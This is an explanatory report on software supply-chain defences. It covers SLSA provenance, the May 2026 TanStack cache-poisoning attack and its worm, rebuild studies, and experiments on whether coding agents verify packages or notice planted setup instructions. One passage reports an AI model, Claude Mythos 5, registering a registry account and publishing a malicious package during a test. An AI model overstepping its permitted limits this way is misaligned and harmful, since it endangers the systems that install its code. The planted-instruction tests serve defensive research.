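The stranger can use GitHub Actions and Sigstore like anyone else, so the first package may have a valid signature and accurate provenance. But GitHub will issue an identity token for Ana and Ben's repository only to a job that runs there. The stranger's certificate therefore contains the address of the stranger's repository, so the policy rejects the package. A policy that required only valid provenance would have accepted it.

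This protection depends on the company applying the right policy. If the stranger publishes under a slightly different name and an agent requests that name by mistake, the company may have no expectations to check the package against. SLSA doesn't directly address such lookalike names. The company could refuse any package whose source it hasn't recorded, but then somebody would have to record a source for each new dependency.

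Ben could write a provenance statement himself, but he couldn't get it signed in the workflow's name. The policy blocks his package even if nothing is wrong with it, because a thief with his upload token would produce the same evidence. This makes publishing harder for honest maintainers in a hurry, as with semver's security fix.

The third package passes because its provenance is accurate. GitHub Actions built it with the expected workflow from the recorded commit. SLSA's verification procedure assumes that the attacker can't write to the source repository, but here the attacker could. The company could also require source attestations, which would show whether a second person had approved the change. Otherwise it has to rely on someone examining the code.

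In a 2024 attack on the Python package Ultralytics, two malicious releases came through the project's own workflow, and two later ones came from somebody using an API token that the project hadn't revoked, according to Santos-Grueiro. The company's policy would have refused the last two and probably accepted the first two. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could still trace the malicious activity because the project used trusted publishing and attestations.

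### How many packages have provenance

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Estimates of how many packages now have provenance differ widely because researchers count different packages.

| Registry | What was counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Popular packages that release regularly | 51.4% |
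| npm | Other packages that release regularly | 25.9% |
| PyPI | Sampled packages that release regularly | About 40% |
| PyPI | All uploads in 2025 | 17% |
| npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems | The latest release of every package | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |

The first three figures come from Santos-Grueiro, who included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. The fourth is from PyPI (2025), which also reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. The last range, from *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026), is much lower partly because registries hold many packages that nobody has updated since provenance became available.

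The booking company would probably see figures closer to the higher ones among its direct dependencies, if those are popular and active. But a project often installs hundreds of packages indirectly, and requiring provenance for all of them would block a large share. Provenance can also be missing from a package's later releases. Of 188 packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples that had stable releases with provenance, 19 later had a stable release without it.

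A registry will also accept a package from an AI agent's account without provenance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 registered a PyPI account with a disposable email address during a misconfigured security test, then published three versions of a malicious package. 15 systems installed the package.

### Independent rebuilding

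Provenance is a statement by the platform that built the package. Someone else can test it by building the same source on separate machines and comparing the results. If an attacker tampered with the original build, a clean rebuild should produce a different file, even when the original provenance has a valid signature. Rebuilding wouldn't help with the booking company's third package, because harmful source produces the same harmful package each time.

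Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild the latest releases of 34,005 packages automatically. Their program worked out which source and tools to use, ran the language's standard build commands and compared the result with the published file. It counted two packages as matching if they differed only in details that don't affect the running code, such as timestamps and documentation. From their figures, the overall success rates work out at roughly:

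| Packages | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Without provenance | 27% | 32% |
| With provenance, but the program ignored it | 51% | 72% |
| With provenance, and the program used it | 53% | 75% |

Packages with provenance were much easier to rebuild, but the provenance was not the main reason. The program did almost as well when it ignored the attestations and found the source by other means. Projects that adopt provenance seem to have more orderly builds already. The study left out packages with no link to a public repository, so rebuild rates for all packages would be lower.

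Most mismatches have innocent causes. Of the causes that Solarin and colleagues identified, 61% were different versions of build tools or dependencies, extra files generated by the original workflow, or edits that workflow made to the source before building. For example, the package tidesurf was built with version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different code. Provenance can also point to the wrong commit. Some release workflows commit changes to the source before publishing, but the provenance records the commit that started the workflow.

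A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a company that rejected every mismatch would reject many legitimate packages. A successful rebuild is more useful, because an attacker would have had to compromise both builds in the same way. Google's OSS Rebuild service publishes attestations for the packages it reproduces. In a comparison on 600 popular packages, OSS Rebuild matched 158, while a program by Solarin and colleagues matched 331. Projects could raise these numbers by recording the exact versions of their build tools.

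### Summary attestations

Few companies can check every attestation for every package they install. Summary attestations, which SLSA also uses for source code, let them delegate this work to a verifier, such as the booking company's security team or an outside service. The verifier examines the evidence once and signs a short statement of the policy it applied, the result and the SLSA level the package reached. According to SLSA, publishers can also use summaries to show that a package passed while keeping the details of its build confidential.

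Under SLSA, a summary can also include the levels of a package's dependencies, which the package's own level doesn't cover. The date library could reach Level 3 even if its table of date conventions came from a stranger's laptop. A verifier can also check the table's own dependencies and the tools that built them, but it has to stop somewhere, since every compiler was built by an earlier one. Users who accept the summary also accept the verifier's decision about where to stop.

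## The TanStack attack of May 2026: malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm within six minutes. They took over TanStack's release workflow while it ran. The workflow used trusted publishing, so they did not need to steal a stored publishing key. The packages therefore had valid provenance naming the correct repository and workflow.

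traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that TanStack's creator, Tanner Linsley, published the same day.

| Time on 11 May (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:49 | An outsider opens a pull request. Two workflows with the privileged trigger start automatically. |
| 11:11 | The outsider adds malicious code, and one of the workflows runs it. |
| 11:29 | That workflow's job saves altered files to the repository's build cache. |
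| 11:31 | The outsider removes the changes and closes the pull request. |
| 19:15 to 19:16 | A maintainer merges two unrelated fixes, and each merge starts the release workflow. |
| 19:20 | The first malicious version of each package starts to appear on npm. |
| 19:26 | The second version of each package appears. |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack. |
| About 21:00 | TanStack finishes checking all 295 of its packages and starts marking the 84 versions as deprecated. |
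| 21:30 | TanStack identifies the faulty workflow, repairs it and deletes its caches. |

TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned about the attack from outsiders. Linsley's summary credits a StepSecurity researcher with finding it within 20 minutes, while the timeline credits a user called carlini with doing so about half an hour after the first release. Kurmi (2026), the StepSecurity researcher, says the company's AI tool for analysing packages detected the malware.

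Removing the packages took longer because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. For nearly all the affected packages, TanStack could only post a warning and ask npm to remove the files. The malicious versions were available for three to four hours, according to a maintainer interviewed in RedMonk's *Jack Herrington on TanStack's npm Mini Shai-Hulud Compromise*.

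Nobody has reported that an AI agent carried out the attack. The malicious commit listed "claude" as its author, with a made-up email address, but Git doesn't verify authors' names. Herrington guesses that the attacker used a model such as Claude to study TanStack's public build files, but offers no evidence. The attack is still relevant to coding agents because their changes run in the same CI jobs as human contributors' changes, and their releases go through the same workflows.

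### The worm and its victims

The malware stole credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm from machines that installed it. It also tried to publish infected versions of any other npm packages the victim maintained, which makes it a worm. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath, according to SLSA (2026). Kurmi attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group whose name appeared on the malware in Trivy's March releases.

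Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, was one of the victims. Its machines ran the malicious code at 19:21, about a minute after the first release, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company replaced the credentials it believed were exposed but missed one. On 14 May, somebody used that credential to start copying all its repositories, including private ones, and later demanded a ransom not to publish them, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

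The company found no unauthorized access to customers' production systems. It says nobody altered its code, although, according to its timeline, it found and reverted changes by accounts linked to the attacker. To establish this, it checked 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications and reviewed 2,300 pull requests in one critical repository. It also froze non-critical code changes for about eight days before starting to lift the freeze.

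Cline and Aqua Security also left old credentials working after their own incidents. Keeping credentials out of malware's reach is more reliable than replacing them afterwards, because a company replacing them has to find every credential the malware could reach.

### Three boundaries that failed

According to Linsley, the attack needed three weaknesses, and none of them would have been enough alone.

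First, an outsider's code ran in a trusted context. TanStack had a workflow that measured how each pull request changed the size of its packages. It used the privileged trigger, then fetched and built the outsider's version. GitHub's approval requirement for new contributors held back TanStack's ordinary test workflow, which nobody approved. But that requirement doesn't apply to the privileged trigger, so the size check started without approval.

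The workflow's author had anticipated part of the danger. One job built the outsider's code with permissions meant to be read-only, and a separate job posted the results. However, a read-only token didn't stop a job from saving files to the cache.

The second weakness was that the size check and the release workflow shared a cache. The altered files stayed in it after the outsider closed the pull request, and the release job loaded them nearly eight hours later. Security researchers call this cache poisoning. It also connected Cline's issue-sorting agent to Cline's release job.

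The third was that code inside the build could use the project's signing identity. Trusted publishing requires the release job to obtain an identity token, but the permission to obtain one applied to everything the job ran, not only its publishing step. The altered files made the tests fail, so the workflow skipped the publishing step. But the attacker's code was already running in the job, and it used the job's identity to publish to npm directly.

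Trusted publishing left no stored key to steal, but it didn't restrict which code could publish while the release job was running.

### What the attestations recorded

The attestations were accurate, but they omitted the facts that mattered:

| Field | What it recorded | What it didn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The malicious package and its fingerprint | That the maintainers never meant to release this file |
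| Builder | GitHub Actions, on GitHub's own runner | That an attacker's code was running there too |
| Repository | TanStack's own | That the job had also loaded an outsider's files from the cache |
| Workflow and branch | The release workflow, on the main branch | That the workflow had skipped its publishing step |
| Source commit | The commit that started the workflow | That the package contained code that wasn't in that commit |

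(SLSA's account confirms the builder, repository, workflow and branch. The other two entries follow from how npm's provenance normally works.)

A company that checked the signature, the fingerprint, the builder and the expected repository and workflow would have accepted all of these packages. A complete list of dependencies might have included the cached files, but SLSA doesn't require a complete list.

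Source provenance wouldn't have helped either, because nobody had merged malicious code into TanStack's main branch. Both commits that started the release workflow were ordinary fixes.

### Level 2 or Level 3

Kurmi and several others reported that the packages had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3. The signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolated builds. Nobody can tell the level from the signature alone, because it depends on how the platform runs its builds.

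According to the SLSA project, the attack violated the Level 3 rules on caches, signing secrets and influence on later builds, and a platform that met those rules would have blocked this route. The project has an interest in defending its own levels, but I think it is right because the rule against cache poisoning is explicit.

If users had required Level 3, they would have blocked the malicious packages, but also every legitimate TanStack release that used npm's built-in provenance. For users to require Level 3 and still install TanStack's releases, TanStack would first have had to change how it built its packages.

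Level 3 also wouldn't have addressed the first weakness, because SLSA doesn't assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe or its permissions are too broad. The outsider's code would still have run in the size check and could have looked for other credentials there. The project also concedes that, more generally, once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no policy about the resulting attestation can repair the damage, because the attestation accurately describes a build the maintainers didn't intend.

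### Which defences would have helped

The attack would have failed if the size check had been unable to write to the release job's cache. GitHub made this restriction the default on 26 June. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), it covers workflows started by comments as well as those with the privileged trigger. As worded, it would also cover Cline's issue-sorting workflow.

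Workflows that start from a push to the main branch, or on a schedule, can still write to the cache, so a malicious dependency that runs in one of them could poison it. The safest release job loads no cache, but it has to download everything again, and TanStack used caches because those downloads are large. GitHub now also lets projects limit cache access for each workflow or job.

TanStack could have built and tested its packages in a job that had no access to the publishing identity, then passed the finished files to a second job that only signed and published them. The attacker's code would have run in the first job, where it could not have used that identity. The second job would never have started, because the tests failed.

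A more careful attacker could get past this by changing the packages without breaking the tests. The second job would then sign and publish the altered files. Linsley acknowledges that TanStack was lucky the tests failed, because an attack that didn't break them might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Staged publishing, which npm made generally available 11 days after the attack, requires a maintainer to approve a package before it is released. A maintainer might have been suspicious of 42 packages waiting for approval after a failed run, or might have approved them because two fixes had just been merged. According to GitHub, since September a trusted publisher can only stage packages unless the maintainers also allow it to publish directly.

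Both of the workflow runs that published malware ended in failure. Tools that verify provenance don't normally check whether a run succeeded, but a project could compare its new npm releases with its workflow results and raise an alert when a failed run has published a package. This would take little work, though it would cause occasional false alarms when a workflow publishes correctly and then fails at a later step.

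SLSA suggests that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since outsiders raised the alarm within about half an hour and much of the remaining delay came from getting the files removed. The alert would have come too late for Grafana Labs, which ran the malware almost immediately. An attack that let the tests pass might not have triggered it. A better alert would flag any release that didn't come from the workflow's publishing step, and Linsley proposes something similar.

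Someone who rebuilt the packages from the recorded commit on separate machines would have got different files, because their build wouldn't have loaded TanStack's poisoned cache. Rebuilt files often differ for harmless reasons, but this difference should have stood out because, according to the official security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), each malicious package contained an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes.

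Rebuilding takes time, so it would have protected only users who waited for the result. SLSA describes a stronger version in which users install the rebuilder's packages instead of the originals. Those users would have avoided TanStack's poisoned cache but would have had to trust the rebuilder's machines.

Users can refuse to install a version until it has been public for a set period. Waiting one day would have protected them in this attack, because the malicious versions were gone within hours. It would also have protected Grafana Labs, which none of the alerts could have done. npm had introduced a setting for this in February, according to Socket (2026).

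In July, GitHub set Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates, to wait three days by default before proposing a new release. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* argues that people usually catch malicious versions of popular packages within hours. Security updates are exempt, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The default affects only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer or agent who installs a package directly needs a similar setting in the package manager.

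A waiting period works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. Outside researchers did this quickly for TanStack. Waiting is less useful against malware that is hard to recognize, such as the backdoor in XZ Utils.

I think the waiting period is the best of these defences for users, because they don't need to know how TanStack builds its packages. Isolating the release job's cache is more important for maintainers because it stops the attack before there is anything to detect.

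### Repairs at TanStack

Masiero's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack removed the privileged trigger from its CI, turned off its build caches and pinned the actions it used to exact commits. TanStack also planned to make a workflow scanner a required check and to let only core maintainers change workflow files. The scanner might have caught the original fault, which nobody at TanStack had looked for even though GitHub had warned about it for years.

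TanStack also considered accepting pull requests only from people it had invited. Its maintainers disagreed about this, partly because many of them had started by opening a pull request as users. Masiero reports that TanStack admits the restriction wouldn't have stopped the attack. That is true if a tool like Vouch enforces the restriction, because it would have acted too late. But GitHub's collaborators-only setting presumably would have stopped the attack, because the attacker couldn't have opened the pull request.

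### Later changes by npm and GitHub

GitHub, which owns npm, changed several defaults over the following months. The new version of its standard step for fetching code would have refused the request that TanStack's size check made, unless a project had changed the default. GitHub is also testing a network firewall for workflows. For now it only records outgoing connections, which could help a project notice stolen credentials leaving a job, but GitHub plans to add blocking.

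npm version 12, released in July, no longer runs packages' installation scripts or fetches dependencies directly from Git repositories unless the user allows it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). These defaults would probably have stopped the TanStack malware from running during installation. Herrington remembers the malware running when a user started their application, but both the post-mortem and OSV say it ran during installation. Other malware could wait until the application starts, and the new defaults wouldn't stop that.

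npm also began scanning new versions before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). It can hold a suspicious package for review or block it. The scan might have caught the TanStack packages, because the attacker had copied published code that researchers could recognize.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* is sceptical. It points out that npm was already scanning every version by April, before the TanStack attack, although a person had to confirm each detection before npm acted. npm hasn't published how much malware the scanner catches or how often it blocks legitimate packages. OpenSourceMalware expects a five-minute scan to find familiar malware and miss code that runs only later or under certain conditions.

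Around January 2027, npm plans to stop accepting direct releases from tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. These tokens will still be able to stage a release for a person to approve. The change wouldn't have prevented the original malicious TanStack releases, which used no stored token, but it should make it harder for a worm to spread using tokens stolen from its victims.

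## Whether agents check provenance before installing: a controlled experiment

A coding agent can read a project's signatures and attestations before installing the software. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents do this unprompted. Shan deposited the hypothesis, scoring rules and analysis plan in an archive before the first trial, so the results couldn't influence them.

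The experiment used six research software projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing. Shan made nine copies of each and asked agents to install them. Most copies had at least one added trust signal, which is published information that helps users check where software comes from.

| What Shan did to the copy | Trials | Trials in which the agent opened a signal first |
|---|---|---|
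| Nothing | 384 | 0 |
| Added a list of the software's components | 192 | 1 |
| Added a signed release | 192 | 0 |
| Added a build attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Added a statement of the project's official channels | 192 | 2 |
| Added a release signed by the wrong identity | 192 | 1 |
| Added an attestation signed by the wrong identity | 192 | 0 |
| Added all four valid signals | 192 | 0 |
| Reproduced contradictions in the project's own descriptive files | 192 | 1 |

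The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model ran in two harnesses, one of which required approval before every command. Shan scored the trials from logs of the files the agents opened and the commands they ran, and ignored the agents' own accounts of their work.

An agent opened a signal first in 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), all of them Sonnet's. In six, Sonnet went on to install the software, and in the other three it ran out of turns or produced unreadable output before installing anything.

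Opening a signature file doesn't verify the signature, and no agent ever ran a command that would have.

Shan also ran 194 trials with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6, using only the unmodified copies and those with all four signals. Kimi opened a signal once and the other two never did. Fable cost about $1.00 per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet, so Shan concludes that paying for a stronger model doesn't lead to verification.

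### How far the result carries

The 0.5% rate depends heavily on the small Qwen model, which accounted for 1,200 of the 1,920 trials. Qwen finished in about two turns on average, too few to explore a project, whereas Sonnet took about 21. Without Qwen, the rate is 9 in 720, or 1.25%. For Sonnet alone, on copies with added signals, it is 8 in 252, or 3.2%, which is about six times the overall rate but still rare.

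The zero for unmodified copies means little because those copies contained none of the files Shan added. The nine trials also came from only two projects. Most involved faasm, which lacks the usual Python packaging files, so Sonnet may have found the signals while working out how to install it.

The agents worked offline, in containers with only basic build tools preinstalled. They couldn't consult a public log such as Sigstore's, and they may have had no program for checking signatures. This could partly explain why no agent ran a verification command, but not why the agents left the files unopened, since reading a local file needs no connection. Two thirds of the installation commands failed, mostly because the containers couldn't download dependencies, but by then the agents had decided to install.

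A bigger problem is that the software came from a local copy. The user had already chosen the project and handed over its files, so an agent could reasonably assume that the user trusted them. The signed release was also a separate archive of the source code, so verifying its signature wouldn't have shown that the local files were genuine unless the agent also compared the two. An agent has more reason to check when it fetches an unfamiliar package from a registry, but Shan didn't test that case.

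Agents didn't open signals more often when they had to ask for approval. They opened one in 3 of 960 trials with approval and 6 of 960 without. But a script granted all 4,498 requests, so the comparison tests only whether having to ask makes a model more careful. A person might have refused, or asked where the software came from. There were also too few cases to tell which harness is better, or which kind of signal attracts more attention.

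Agents rarely check the provenance of software when nobody asks them to verify it, so maintainers who publish attestations can't count on agents to read them. There is less evidence about stronger models, because about half of their trials used copies with nothing to find. Fable completed only 50 trials before Shan's budget ran out, and its true rate could be as high as 7%.

The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent would recognize the wrong signer, because none of them checked. Shan recommends building verification into the harness, which seems sensible, but neither harness had such a step, so its effect is untested.

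### Whether agents notice a suspicious installation

Agents that skip signature checks might still notice obvious problems. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) planted problems in the setup instructions and related files of Python projects. They tested twelve scenarios on nine harness-model pairings, which covered four harnesses and seven models. An agent succeeded only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything, because a malicious package may run its code during installation.

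| Problem | Combinations, out of nine, that caught it in at least 90% of runs |
|---|---|
| An obviously misspelled package name | 9 |
| A plausible variant of a name, such as one without its hyphen | 5 |
| An untrusted registry on the user's own machine | 1 |
| An untrusted registry on the public internet | 3 |
| A version with a known vulnerability | 0 |
| An error message telling the agent to install something | 9 |

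Bagmar and Saraf suspect that models learned about misspelled names from security advisories. Instructions to use an additional registry are much harder to judge, because many companies have legitimate private ones.

No agent refused a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. A warning after installation is still useful because the developer can update the package before anyone exploits the flaw, though it is much less useful if the package has already stolen a password.

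The same model could do well in one harness and badly in another. Opus caught the local registry in all 10 runs with Claude Code but only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse with the public registry, catching it in none of 10 runs with Claude Code and all 10 with Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to Copilot's security-focused instructions. These explanations are less certain than the differences themselves, because the two products differ in many other ways.

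Specific instructions helped a lot. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions for known vulnerabilities, it refused a vulnerable one in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. With instructions about names and sources, OpenAI's models detected a hidden registry 93% of the time, up from 0%, but they still installed a vulnerable version every time. A developer who relies on instructions therefore has to anticipate each kind of problem.

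Requesting a security review after installation can also reveal a malicious package, but too late to prevent an attack. Sonnet installed a malicious package in 10 of 10 runs, then identified it every time the user requested a review. Sonnet was able to recognize the package, but the setup task hadn't prompted it to check.

### Package names that models invent

A model asked for code sometimes names a plausible package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the package.

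*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who had tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the original study, an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models and checked the packages they named against PyPI and npm. The models had invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of them, about the same share as the better commercial models two years earlier. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the others. Small open models can still be much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model invented 39% of the packages it named across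 four programming languages.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models, though the registries block some of the names. Attackers don't seem to be doing this on a large scale. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless reservations. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

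These rates probably overstate the risk from an agent that can look things up. Churilov's models answered without consulting a registry, whereas an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package usually gets an error and can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds. Bagmar and Saraf ran one small test of agents, using a project that needed the well-known package Celery but didn't name it in its instructions. All seven models worked out the correct name every time, though less familiar packages might be harder.

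### Checks that don't depend on the model

A harness or package manager can block a package even if the model selects it, for example by allowing only fixed versions with known fingerprints. Python's package manager, pip, doesn't check for tampering by default, but its *Secure installs* describes a stricter mode in which the user lists an exact version and a fingerprint for every package, including indirect dependencies. The installation fails if anything is missing or doesn't match. The fingerprints have to be stored locally, because an attacker who could alter a package on the registry might also alter the fingerprint published there.

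The agent shouldn't be able to add fingerprints to this list itself, because if it recorded one for a malicious package, that package would pass every later check.

Approved registries address the problem that Bagmar and Saraf's agents handled badly. Bagmar and Saraf suggest blocking unknown registries until a person confirms them. A package manager can also tie a package to one registry, which stops another registry from substituting a package with the same name and version, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. The head of the security company Semgrep warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) that attackers may then concentrate on companies' private registries.

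Making signature checks mandatory takes more work because they are a separate step in the usual tools. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* tells users to install dependencies first and then run the command that checks their signatures. The same command also verifies provenance, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. PyPI's *Consuming attestations* describes a separate program for checking a file by hand. To block a bad package, a company has to run such a check between download and installation.

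Bagmar and Saraf built a small program that runs similar checks on names, registries and known vulnerabilities, but not on signatures. It inspects Claude Code's installation commands before they run. It caught 10 of 11 scenarios, missing only the misleading error message, which every model had caught. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages.

The program's designers tested it on the attacks they had built it to stop, so it may do worse on others. It also recognizes only some installation commands, and an agent can install packages in other ways. Running the agent in a sandbox that can connect only to an approved registry is more reliable, because the restriction applies whichever command the agent uses.

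### One installation request under a strict policy

Suppose the company with the booking site runs its own registry, which checks packages from PyPI before making them available. Its agent works in a sandbox that can't reach any other registry, and the agent can't change the policy or the list of approved versions. The agent reads a tutorial that recommends installing "datelibrary" from an unfamiliar site.

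1. The agent tries the unfamiliar site. The sandbox blocks the connection, and the harness tells the agent to use the company's registry.
2. The agent asks the company's registry for datelibrary. Nobody has approved that name, so the registry refuses. It would refuse an invented name in the same way, even if an attacker had registered it on PyPI.
3. The agent finds the approved name, date-library, and requests the newest version, 3.2. The company has a fingerprint only for 3.1, so its registry downloads 3.2 without running any of its code.
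4. The registry verifies the signature and confirms that the attestation names Ana and Ben's repository and release workflow. It finds no known vulnerabilities, and the version is old enough to satisfy the company's waiting period.
5. Version 3.2 needs a new release of the table of date conventions, which has no attestation. The registry puts the request on hold. The agent can use version 3.1, whose dependencies already have approval, or ask a person to decide.
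6. A developer examines the table and approves that exact release. The registry adds the fingerprints of both packages to the approved list.
7. The package manager downloads both files, compares them with the recorded fingerprints and installs them.

The next agent that needs these versions only has to complete the last step. The model's judgement matters very little in this process, because neither of the agent's two bad requests could do any harm.

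The developer's judgement in step 6 matters much more, and the policy will often require it because many packages have no provenance. The security researcher Paul McCarty, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, worries that developers will approve whatever npm's new defaults block, because they mainly want their software to build. A company could have the same problem if its registry held every second request.

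Broad exceptions are also dangerous. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned on pnpm's rule against releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones. About 37% exempted some releases, usually by exact version, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages. The rule blocks a legitimate release of the axios package that its maintainers published by hand. A project that exempts all of axios to allow that release also lets in the malicious version that an attacker later published from a maintainer's account. Exempting only the legitimate release would have kept the malicious version out.

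A release like TanStack's could still get through if nobody discovered the malware during the waiting period. The company's list would then contain the malicious package's fingerprint, and its agents would keep installing that version until somebody removed it.
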